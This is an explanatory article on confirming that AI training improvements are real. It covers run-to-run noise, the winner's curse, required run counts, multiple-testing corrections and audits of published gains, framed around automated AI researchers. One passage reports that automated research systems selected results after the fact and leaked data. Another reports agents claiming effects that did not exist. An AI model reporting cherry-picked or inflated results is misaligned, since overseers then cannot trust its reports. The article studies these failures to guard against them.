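# Verifying that an AI research improvement is real, and whether this limits automated research

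## What confirming an improvement involves

An algorithmic improvement in AI research is a change to a model's architecture, optimizer, data handling or training procedure that gives a better model for the same amount of computation ("compute"), or an equally good model for less. People have long found such changes by trying many and keeping the ones that work. AI systems now do part of this work. An AI agent that proposes a change, writes the code, runs the experiment and decides what to try next is called an automated researcher. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached an earlier stage, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it hoped to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

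When a person or an AI agent finds a change that scores higher in an experiment, the change may not be a real improvement. The score may have risen by luck, the researcher may have set up the older method badly, or the gain may disappear in a larger model. Checking for these problems takes computing time and expert attention, and researchers disagree about whether this limits how fast automated research can go.

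### How a language model gets its score

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which in large models number in the billions or more. A training run starts from random parameters and repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, a program measures how wrong the predictions were, and the optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters, adjusts them to reduce the error.

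A model's loss measures its prediction error. It is the average over all tokens of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one quarter, the loss would be 1.39. Researchers compute the loss on text they kept out of training, because a model can partly memorize its training text. This validation loss is the usual measure in small experiments.

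Validation loss takes little compute to measure, but it is still a proxy for the result researchers care about. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company trained a three-billion-parameter model called SmolLM3, gives two cases where comparing losses can be misleading. Training on Wikipedia produces a lower loss than training on web pages, because the next token is easier to predict, but the resulting model need not be more capable. Losses also can't be compared directly before and after a change to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Researchers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, but these are noisy too. In its small experiments, Hugging Face used only 1,000 questions from each benchmark, accepting some extra noise for speed, and it dropped one benchmark as too noisy.

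Any comparison needs a baseline, which is the existing method tuned as carefully as the new one. It also needs to account for chance. The starting parameters and the order of the training text are typically random, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in seed end with different scores, and the spread of such scores is called run-to-run variation.

When a change beats its baseline, researchers often state the size of the gain as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the baseline would need to match the new method. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes figures that AI companies could report about their own research, counts efficiency in much the same way, so reaching a fixed benchmark score with half the compute is a twofold improvement. It adds that accurate estimates could require companies to train extra systems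 that they will never use in production. This extra training follows from the definition, since nobody knows how much compute the baseline would need until somebody trains it.

### One change, from idea to adoption

Suppose an agent suspects that a language model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, should have a higher learning rate than the rest of the model. The learning rate sets the size of each update in AdamW, which has long been the standard optimizer for language models.

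An agent's hunch about how large a gain to expect probably comes from published papers, many of which report large gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers whose inventors claimed they train models between 1.4 and 3 times as fast as AdamW, yet developers of large models had adopted hardly any of them. An agent that has learned to expect twofold gains will not be suspicious enough when it sees one.

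Next the agent writes the code, and the code may change more than the agent intended. Hugging Face points out that giving a model separate tables for reading and producing tokens, a common architectural change, doubles the parameters in that part, so the "improved" model is also bigger. A data-handling mistake can let validation text into the training text, which lowers the loss for a reason unrelated to the learning rate. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an examination of AI systems that automate scientific research, found this kind of data leakage in practice, along with unsuitable benchmarks, misused metrics and results that the systems had selected after the fact.

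The next step is a screening run, a small or short experiment for deciding which ideas should get more compute. Hugging Face's standard screening run trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs about a day and a half, or roughly 290 GPU-hours. The main SmolLM3 run took 276,480 GPU-hours, nearly a thousand times as many. Screening runs are small enough that the agent can try forty learning rates for the embedding layer and report the best. Part of the best score's lead is due to luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

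The baseline is the other weak point at this stage. Wen and colleagues took a training recipe that several optimizer papers had used for their AdamW baselines and tuned only its learning rate. AdamW then trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. If the agent had tested its idea against the untuned recipe, it could have reported a large gain that came only from partly correcting a badly chosen learning rate. Stopping early is also risky. Training recipes usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of rival optimizers cross during that phase, so the optimizer that leads halfway through may finish behind.

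An idea that survives gets a confirmation run, a larger or repeated experiment meant to establish that the gain is real. The agent should tune the baseline as hard as the new method, use fresh seeds, train to the end and increase the size of the model. Wen and colleagues did much of this for eleven optimizers, including AdamW. They adjusted the settings one at a time until no adjustment helped, repeated this for six combinations of model size and data, and then extrapolated the best settings to a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A change whose benefit grows or shrinks with the size of the run is a scale-dependent improvement. Even the larger of these models is tiny next to a frontier-scale run, one about as large as those that produced the strongest current models,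 so a confirmation run of this size can still show a gain from a change that would do nothing at the frontier.

Finally, the developer combines the change with many others in a frontier-scale run. Hugging Face's rule for experiments is to change one thing at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell what caused a gain. The final run doesn't follow this rule. A developer has little reason to train a second model of that size just to leave out one change, such as a new learning rate, so if the new model is good, the useless changes get credit along with the useful ones. New problems can also first appear in this run. Hugging Face had to restart its main run after a trillion tokens because of a scaling problem it had not expected.

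### Repetition, scale and judgment

The example involves three kinds of work. One is repetition, which means running the same comparison with several seeds to distinguish a real gain from run-to-run variation. Small gains need the most repetition, because detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. Repetition is also the easiest of the three to automate, because an agent can launch the runs in parallel and average the results.

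Confirming an improvement at scale means training models large enough to learn whether the gain persists. Hugging Face confidently discards a change that hurts at small scale, and keeps testing one that helps, using longer runs and models closer to the final one. This rule can reject changes that help only at larger scale. Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five current and former researchers at leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). One said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, researchers who tested it only on a small model would have rejected it. How often this happens matters because, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*,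 much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes whose benefits depend on scale.

Repeating runs multiplies the compute that each one needs. Five runs of the baseline and five of the new method would take about 2,900 GPU-hours at the size of Hugging Face's screening run, and about 2.8 million at the size of its main run. Developers therefore repeat runs only at small scale, test a few things at medium scale and accept some doubt about the rest. Even so, Hugging Face's experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 used 161,280 GPU-hours, well over half of what the main run used, although SmolLM3 is a small model that began from a proven recipe.

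Confirming an improvement also takes judgment about whether the measure, the comparison and the claim are sound, which more runs cannot replace. A leaked validation set, for example, gives the same excellent result with every seed. Two careful teams can also reach different answers. Wen and colleagues found that an optimizer called Muon clearly beat one called Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse in a benchmark at about the same time. Wen's team traced most of the discrepancy to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, which differed because the teams used different hardware. Neither ranking was a mistake, so someone still has to decide which set-up better resembles the run where the optimizer will be used. OpenAI says its people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

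Confirming a result can take much less work in mathematics than in AI research. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof mechanically, so there is no need to average over random seeds or test whether the result holds at a larger scale. Some judgment is still needed. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI in science, describes a gap between the theorem stated in an OpenAI preprint and the version that Lean checked.

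### The bottleneck claim and its opposite

Suppose agents submit *c* candidate changes a month, the laboratory can afford to confirm *n* a month, and a share *h* of those it sends to confirmation, the hit rate, turn out to be real. The number of confirmed improvements a month is then

*h* × min(*c*, *n*)

More ideas mean more progress until *c* reaches *n*, after which they only lengthen the queue. A laboratory that can run 20 confirmations a month, with a hit rate of one in ten, gets two improvements a month whether its agents submit 20 candidates or 2,000. The bottleneck claim is that if proposing and coding ideas becomes nearly free while confirming them does not, the speed of confirmation sets the speed of progress.

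*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) reports Jerry Tworek's argument that as agents get better at producing research, the bottleneck moves from generation to verification. In March 2024, Forethought asked researchers to imagine a company with 900 times its present supply of thinking. Most named the running time of experiments as the main remaining constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. This evidence is limited because Forethought interviewed only five people, found through personal contacts, about a situation none of them had seen.

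The premise that ideas and code become very easy to produce is only partly true so far. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

The opposing claim is that better judgment and better small experiments can replace most large runs. In the formula, better judgment raises *h*, and experiments that use less compute raise *n*. If the laboratory above lifted its hit rate to three in ten, it would get six improvements a month from the same 20 confirmations. If each confirmation also used a quarter as much compute, it would get 24. The 2,000 candidates may then be useful after all, because someone with good research taste (the skill of judging which ideas are worth pursuing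 before a decisive experiment) can pick a better 20 from a larger pool. However, *h* cannot exceed one, and once it reaches that limit, the laboratory can only get more improvements by using less compute per confirmation or adding more compute.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the fullest case for this side. It summarises the sceptic's view as "ML is empirical. You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." It replies that research needs compute only to run experiments, and that each gain in efficiency lets a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. It also argues that abundant AI labour could design experiments better, stop the hopeless ones early and extrapolate from smaller models. Finally, it notes that over ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so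 fewer experiments near the frontier were possible, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck claim, but a weaker one against a milder form, because the number of researchers also grew in those years and may have hidden a rise in the resources needed for each improvement.

Some experimental work also suggests that checking is not always what holds agents back. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) kept the source of ideas fixed, varied how strictly a program checked them, and found that stricter checking did not yield better discoveries. The mix of ideas going in seemed to matter instead. But its checkers were exact, like a proof assistant, so the experiment left out the noise and scale that make improvements in model training take a lot of compute to confirm. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026)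 moved agents to faster processors with a matched budget, and an automated reviewer's score for the papers by one agent, Codex, fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that experiment design, not compute, was the limit. But it also found that such reviewers are too generous to AI-written papers, so the score is weak evidence for that conclusion.

The two sides disagree most about how much we can learn about a large model from a small experiment. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant observed that if compute is a hard bottleneck, then past some point an experiment ten times smaller yields ten times less information. Another found that implausible. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also treats whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a central question.

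The Muon optimizer began, as the blogger varunneal recounts, in a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and developers later used it for large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. The small experiments had identified a real improvement but were a poor guide to its size. Muon's inventors and early adopters claimed that it doubled training speed, whereas Wen and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.3 times in their smallest models and 1.1 times in their largest. That error would matter little to a developer deciding whether to adopt Muon at all, but it could mislead one choosing between Muon and a rival with a speedup of 1.2 times.

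## How noise and selection create false gains

Telling a speedup of 1.1 times from one of 1.2 times requires detecting a small difference despite run-to-run variation. One formula gives the number of runs needed. Another gives how much the best score overstates the improvement when an agent tries hundreds of changes and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both treat a score as the method's true average plus a random error.

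### Where the random error comes from

A training run's seed sets both the starting parameters and the order of the training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the two effects separately in language models of 300 million parameters, with five training runs for each case. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied and 0.0072 when only the text order varied. If the two effects were independent, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only rough estimates, but the results fit earlier findings that a small disturbance early in training is enough to cause most of the spread. Fixing the text order therefore removes little of the noise. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found that benchmark accuracy varied substantially between seeds when every run saw the text in the same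 order, in larger models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

Two runs with the same seed can also differ. GPUs add numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order in which partial results arrive. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to operate websites and measured how much runs differ when the data and seed stay the same. On the three tasks they analysed, the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from differences between identical runs and from which training examples the model got. On the hardest task, the runs fell into two groups, with about a 30% chance of a run landing in the group that failed, so an average and a standard deviation describe the results badly.

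Benchmark scores have sampling error because a benchmark includes only some of the questions one could ask. If a model can answer a share *p* of all such questions, its score on *m* of them has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*), which is 1.6 percentage points for *p* = 0.5 and 1,000 questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points for its 1,000-question benchmark and roughly twice as much variation between training runs. The error bar usually reported with a benchmark score covers only the sampling error, and adding questions does not reduce the variation between training runs.

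Tuning is also noisy, because two searches for good settings can find different ones. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated tuning searches 20 times on small image, text and protein models. The searches caused about as much variance as the starting parameters did, and resampling the data caused more than either. The ranking of these sources may differ for large language models, but a researcher who tunes once and then averages over seeds hasn't averaged out the noise from tuning.

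### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of a method's scores across runs, and let δ be the true gain of the new method over the baseline. The average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). An agent that accepts a change when this difference exceeds some threshold will accept a worthless change with probability α, the false-positive rate, and miss a real gain of δ with probability β. The power of the test is 1 − β.

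Write *z*_α for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. To keep the false-positive rate at α, the threshold must be *z*_α standard deviations above zero. To catch the gain with power 1 − β, δ must lie another *z*_β standard deviations above the threshold. This gives δ = (*z*_α + *z*_β)σ√(2/*n*), and therefore

*n* per method = 2(*z*_α + *z*_β)²(σ/δ)²

For a 1% false-positive rate and 90% power, *z*_α is 2.33 and *z*_β is 1.28. If the run-to-run variation and the real gain are both 0.5%, each method needs about 26 runs. If the gain is only 0.1%, each needs about 650. With runs the size of Hugging Face's screening run, testing for the 0.5% gain would take about 15,000 GPU-hours. Testing for the 0.1% gain would take about 380,000, which is more than the main SmolLM3 run took.

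Most researchers do far fewer runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that recent comparisons of models with one to eight billion parameters used a single run per method. With one run each and the numbers above, a real gain of 0.5% looks like a loss 24% of the time, and a gain of 0.1% looks like a loss 44% of the time. Sahu and Pandey estimated that if a typical published gain for computer-use agents came from one run with noise like theirs, it would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

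Bouthillier and colleagues simulated researchers who accept a new method if it beats the old one by the typical margin of published gains, about 2σ. With one run per method, the researchers accepted about 10% of worthless changes and missed about 75% of worthwhile ones. Averaging 50 runs brought the false positives below 5% but raised the share of worthwhile changes missed to about 90%, because gains smaller than 2σ could then rarely clear the margin by luck. Extra runs help researchers find worthwhile changes only if they lower the required margin as they add runs.

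The formula also assumes that the researcher knows σ. An estimate from five seeds is typically off by about a third, so the number of runs *n*, which depends on σ², can easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Signal and Noise* (2025) argues that repeating seeds takes too much compute at large scale and proposes measuring the variation among the last few saved copies of the model from a single run instead. This takes almost no extra compute, but the copies share a seed and a training history, so their variation doesn't show how much a second run's result would differ.

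Comparisons can need far fewer runs than these numbers suggest if the measure is less noisy or the runs are paired. With three seeds per method, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* could rule out that one of its constraints lowered the loss by more than 0.0025 in a model of 3.1 billion parameters. In pairing, the new method and the baseline share a seed, and the researcher averages the differences. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, and the gains over those scores were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Pairing did not help on a grammar benchmark in the same study, where the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

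### Why the best of many looks better than it is

Now suppose an agent tries *J* changes, none of which does anything. Every change has the same true average μ, so the score of change *j* is μ + σ*Z*_j, where *Z*_j is a standard normal variable. The best score is μ plus σ times the largest of the *Z*s, and its expected value is

μ + σ*c*_J

where *c*_J is the expected maximum of *J* standard normal draws. All *J* draws lie below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)^J, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that one of them does. Differentiating that gives the density of the maximum, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to average over it numerically. The constant is 0 for one draw, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

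With run-to-run variation of 0.5%, the best of 100 worthless changes, each run once, appears about 1.25% better than the baseline. The best of 1,000 appears about 1.6% better. The bias comes entirely from choosing the maximum, since each individual score is an unbiased estimate.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this for business decisions, where the "optimizer" is a manager who picks the option with the highest estimated value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof in a few lines that does not require a normal distribution. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as great as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

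The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) considers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. On average, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85σ if the options are equal, by 0.54σ if they are one σ apart and by 0.21σ if they are two σ apart. (The original paper gave 0.22σ and 0.05σ for the last two because of a simulation error.) Automated research on a mature training recipe looks more like the case of equal options, because most candidate changes do little and the few real gains are small compared with the noise.

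### False gains among many ideas

A laboratory usually wants every real improvement it can find, so it tests each idea against a threshold. Suppose agents submit 1,000 ideas and 20 of them are real improvements. At a 1% false-positive rate and 90% power, the laboratory accepts about 10 of the 980 others and 18 of the 20 real ones, so more than a third of the accepted ideas are false positives. At a 5% rate, it accepts about 49 false positives and the same 18 real improvements, so nearly three in four are false. The stricter test needs 26 runs per method instead of 17, so about 50% more runs cut the false share roughly in half.

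The proportion of accepted gains that are false depends on the share of ideas that are real, so testing more ideas does not by itself change it. If 10,000 ideas contained 200 real ones, the laboratory would accept about 98 false gains and 180 true ones, the same mixture as before. But people and agents tend to try their most promising ideas first, so the share of real ideas tends to fall as they test more. If the 10,000 ideas contained only 80 real ones, the laboratory would accept about 99 false gains and 72 true ones.

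False gains can do little harm to the final result. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes a round to a program that classifies forest types, over 200 rounds and 30 runs. Under a rule that kept the best-scoring change in each round, 75 of the kept changes, nearly 20%, were false gains. Yet final accuracy on fresh data rose by 7.04 points, about the same as the 7.02 points under a strict rule that kept no false gains. Most of the false gains were small, and the large real gains outweighed them.

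False gains do more harm in a laboratory that trains large models. Each accepted change adds code that engineers must maintain, and a false gain leads researchers and agents to look for more ideas of the same useless kind. Changes that bring no real gain may also reduce performance on average. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were improvements.

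### How one validation set wears out

Repeating a run with fresh seeds averages out the randomness of training, but every run is still scored on the same validation questions. Some of those questions happen to suit one kind of model, and some of their answers may be wrong. An agent that keeps changes because they score higher on that set may keep some that only suit these quirks, and its next ideas build on them. After enough rounds, the score can keep climbing while true performance stands still or falls.

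Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed how selection creates false gains, using an artificial problem for which they could compute the true error. They tuned a classifier's settings step by step on 1,000 small datasets. The validation error and the true error both fell for about 30 to 40 steps, and then the validation error kept falling while the true error rose. On real data, the effect was often as large as the difference between learning algorithms.

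Hu and Tang measured the effect in their self-improving loops by testing the results on 600 questions the loops never used. When a loop chose its rewrites using the same 16 questions throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, the 16-question loops showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

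A large evaluation set is clearly the main defence against false gains. In the forest experiment, the best-of-round rule overstated its final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 evaluation examples and by 0.15 points with 10,000. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that studies of heavily reused benchmarks have often found less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. Pretraining experiments are less at risk because a laboratory can easily measure validation loss on millions of tokens. An agent running thousands of trials will produce the largest false gains on benchmarks with a few hundred questions.

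A change that wins by luck also distorts later decisions if the agent uses its old score as the bar for the next idea. Suppose the best of 100 worthless changes becomes the new baseline with a recorded lead of 1.25%. An idea that is truly 0.5% better then has about a 7% chance of beating the bar in a single run, compared with 84% if the bar were the baseline's true average. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. In their loops, the gains from later accepted changes were less inflated than those from early ones, as lock-in predicts, but they could not show that it caused real improvements to be rejected. Rerunning the baseline with new seeds removes the part of the problem that comes from training noise.

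### What the remedies cost

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to share the baseline. When a laboratory compares a thousand ideas with one method, it can run that method a few hundred times and treat its average as known. This removes the factor of 2 from the sample-size formula, so each idea needs 13 runs instead of 26. However, any remaining error in the baseline's average shifts all thousand comparisons in the same direction.

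Another remedy is to rerun only the apparent winners with new seeds. The new runs have new errors, so their average is free of the winner's curse, provided the researcher discards the first average. Researchers can instead correct for many comparisons by making the threshold stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests and an overall rate of 5%, each test is allowed a rate of 0.005%. The table applies these procedures to the 1,000 ideas, with a shared baseline, 0.5% noise and real gains of 0.5%.

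| Procedure | Training runs of new ideas | False gains accepted | Real gains accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every idea at 5% | 9,000 | 49 | 18 |
| Test every idea at 1% | 13,000 | 10 | 18 |
| Test every idea with a Bonferroni correction | 27,000 | Almost none | 18 |
| Give each idea 4 runs, then give those that lead by 0.25% another 13 | 6,200 | 2 | 15 |

The two-stage procedure in the last row loses three real gains, but it uses less than half the runs of the 1% test and accepts far fewer false gains. At the size of Hugging Face's screening run, it would still use about 1.8 million GPU-hours, over six times as much as the main SmolLM3 run. Detecting gains of 0.1% would take 25 times that. An agent can repeat runs this much only on much smaller models.

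Stopping weak candidates early saves more compute. Abandoning every idea whose first run scores below the baseline's average removes half the worthless ideas after one run each, but also loses 16% of the real ones. Stopping partway through a training run is riskier because loss curves can cross late, as Wen and colleagues saw. Early success needs more caution than early failure, because an agent that checks after every run and accepts an idea the first time it looks good has many chances to be fooled by noise. It therefore needs a stricter threshold at each check.

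In the table, the Bonferroni correction keeps 90% power only because each idea gets more runs to make up for the stricter threshold. If each idea were limited to 13 runs, power would fall to about 39%, and the laboratory would find 8 of the 20 real gains. The correction also needed more data in the forest experiment. With 2,000 evaluation examples, a Bonferroni rule made no false promotions but improved accuracy by only 2.35 points. With 10,000 examples, it improved accuracy by 6.90 points, close to the best-of-round rule's 7.19.

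A correction for the number of tests still assumes that earlier results on the same data did not shape the candidates. Under Sun and colleagues' strict rule, the agent learns only whether a change was accepted, never its score. Information about the evaluation set can then reach the agent only through the list of past decisions, and the rule divides its error allowance among all possible lists. With eight candidates a round, there are about 80 million possible lists after 99 rounds and three acceptances. The method remains usable because the evidence a new change needs grows only with the logarithm of that number. However, the guarantee covers only the evaluation examples, so if the agent trains each candidate once, the test can show that one trained model beats another even when the difference came from a lucky seed.

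A held-out test that the agent rarely uses needs even fewer evaluations. Hu and Tang scored only the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as large as a typical gain, so such a test can check the overall gain from a long campaign but can't rank its individual steps.

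Shrinkage needs no extra runs. It multiplies each measured gain by *s*²/(*s*² + σ²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects of similar ideas and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If true effects centre on zero with *s* = 0.1%, and σ = 0.5%, the factor is 0.04 and a measured gain of 1.25% becomes an expected gain of about 0.05%. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another from a year later both used this kind of Bayesian analysis. Ben-Haim objects that somebody must supply the distribution of true effects. An automated laboratory is unusually well placed to do so because it keeps records of thousands of earlier ideas, but only if it has measured some of them precisely.

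How often an agent should repeat runs instead of trying new ideas depends on the noise. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models 60 noisy measurements to find the best protein in a simulated laboratory. On an artificial dataset, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeats and beat every model. Three of the models used 75% to 94% for repeats, and one used 14%. On data from two real proteins, where good and bad candidates were easier to tell apart, the best scripted strategies hardly repeated anything. Saving the repeats for the end worked poorly. When Karim and Keon replaced the last round of the model that rarely repeated with re-tests of its top candidates, it recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong one.

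Whoever chooses the test should fix it in advance. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents financial data that contained no real effects, and they reported finding one in 16% to 44% of cases, compared with 8% for a conventional corrected test. Specifying a significance level reduced false positives, but the agents also found fewer real effects.

Rerunning a program with new seeds can confirm that the program works without showing that the idea behind it does. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write several programs for each idea, picked the best and tested it on separate data. The winning programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points under two ways of running the agents, while new programs for the same ideas beat it by 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the difference, so its size is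 uncertain. The winners kept some of their lead on new data, so a laboratory that only wants the gain should keep the winning code. One that wants to build on the idea should test a second implementation. Ning and colleagues calculate that this is better value than a second seed unless writing the program costs roughly ten times as much as training it.

### When small gains add up

If ten real gains of 0.1% add up to 1%, confirming them as a bundle takes about 7 runs per method, while confirming each one separately would take 650. Testing in bundles is therefore the obvious way to use changes too small to confirm alone, but a bundle can pass even when half of its changes do nothing.

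*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which describes an agent for spacecraft control problems, tests edits as a bundle and removes them one at a time once the bundle has beaten the measured seed noise. But checking whether a single edit contributes 0.1% takes as many runs as testing it alone. Pruning can find the edits that produce most of the gain or do serious harm, but it can't determine whether the small ones help.

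If the changes don't affect one another much, a better design is to switch many of them on and off independently across one set of runs and, for each change, compare the average of the runs that include it with the average of those that don't. With 52 runs, each change is on in 26 and off in 26, so an agent can test a dozen changes for gains of 0.5% with the number of runs normally needed to test one. This is the opposite of Hugging Face's rule of changing one thing at a time.

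Gains tend to combine fully when they act on different parts of the problem. A cleaner dataset and a faster optimizer that each speed up training by 1.1 times might together give 1.21 times. Two changes that both stabilise the start of training may give only 1.1 times together, because the second has nothing left to fix. Measuring this interaction directly requires training four versions (neither change, each alone and both), and the estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction as large as the gain itself therefore takes four times as many runs, or 208 instead of 52 in the example with a 0.5% gain. If two changes are redundant, removing either one alone doesn't lower the score, so an agent that tests each removal separately can end up deleting both and losing the whole gain.

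## What re-tests of published improvements found

Researchers published false gains long before AI agents could write training code. Since about 2017, several groups have re-tested other researchers' reported improvements under common conditions and counted how many held up. The recurring causes of failure in these audits are under-tuned baselines, reliance on a single codebase, too few seeds and too few benchmarks.

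### Under-tuned baselines

In 2017, the usual language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared it with two newer designs that had better reported results, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS. NAS was the winner of an automated search through thousands of designs, which makes it a precursor of the gains that AI agents now report. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small, widely used text dataset, the best earlier LSTM had scored 69.0, the highway network 65.4 and NAS 62.4.

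Melis and colleagues gave the three designs the same number of parameters and used a program to search for the best settings for each. With 24 million parameters, the LSTM reached 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. All three improved, but the LSTM improved most and took the lead. Seeds and rounding moved the scores by only about 0.4. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had tuned their own design harder than the old one, and they called such uneven tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development".

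Optimizer research had the same problem. Wen and colleagues summarise *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, a large comparison from 2020, as showing that the best optimizer depends on the task and that unequal tuning can account for most claimed speedups. Their own study of language models reached a similar conclusion five years later. They corrected an under-tuned AdamW recipe from GPT-3 that at least five optimizer papers had copied, so one badly chosen learning rate had inflated a whole group of claims.

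*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argued that progress had stalled because there was no convincing way to compare training algorithms, and it introduced a benchmark called AlgoPerf to provide one. Entrants submit an algorithm and a range of settings to search. The range must be the same for every task, so entrants can't tune by hand for each one. The organisers then train eight models, for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, on identical hardware and time how long each takes to reach a target score. The baseline goes through the same procedure.

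*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition, in which five of the ten scored entries beat the baseline. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained models about 28% faster on average. Under stricter rules that allowed no outside tuning, only one of five entries, Schedule-Free AdamW, beat the baseline, by about 8%. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports newer results from an updated benchmark that includes a language model. A revised version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and an entry whose settings made it effectively the same as AdamW came second.

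### One codebase

Two programs can implement the same method and perform very differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that trains a program by trial and error using rewards. Each implementation used the same settings to train a simulated cheetah to run, and their average scores over five random seeds were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who compared a new algorithm with the weakest implementation could report a large gain over TRPO without beating the best implementation.

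Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, looked for a similar effect in the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Researchers had proposed many modifications to it, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang and colleagues rebuilt about 50 variants in one codebase at Google, most with about as many parameters or operations as a 223-million-parameter baseline. They trained each with nearly identical settings and tested it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

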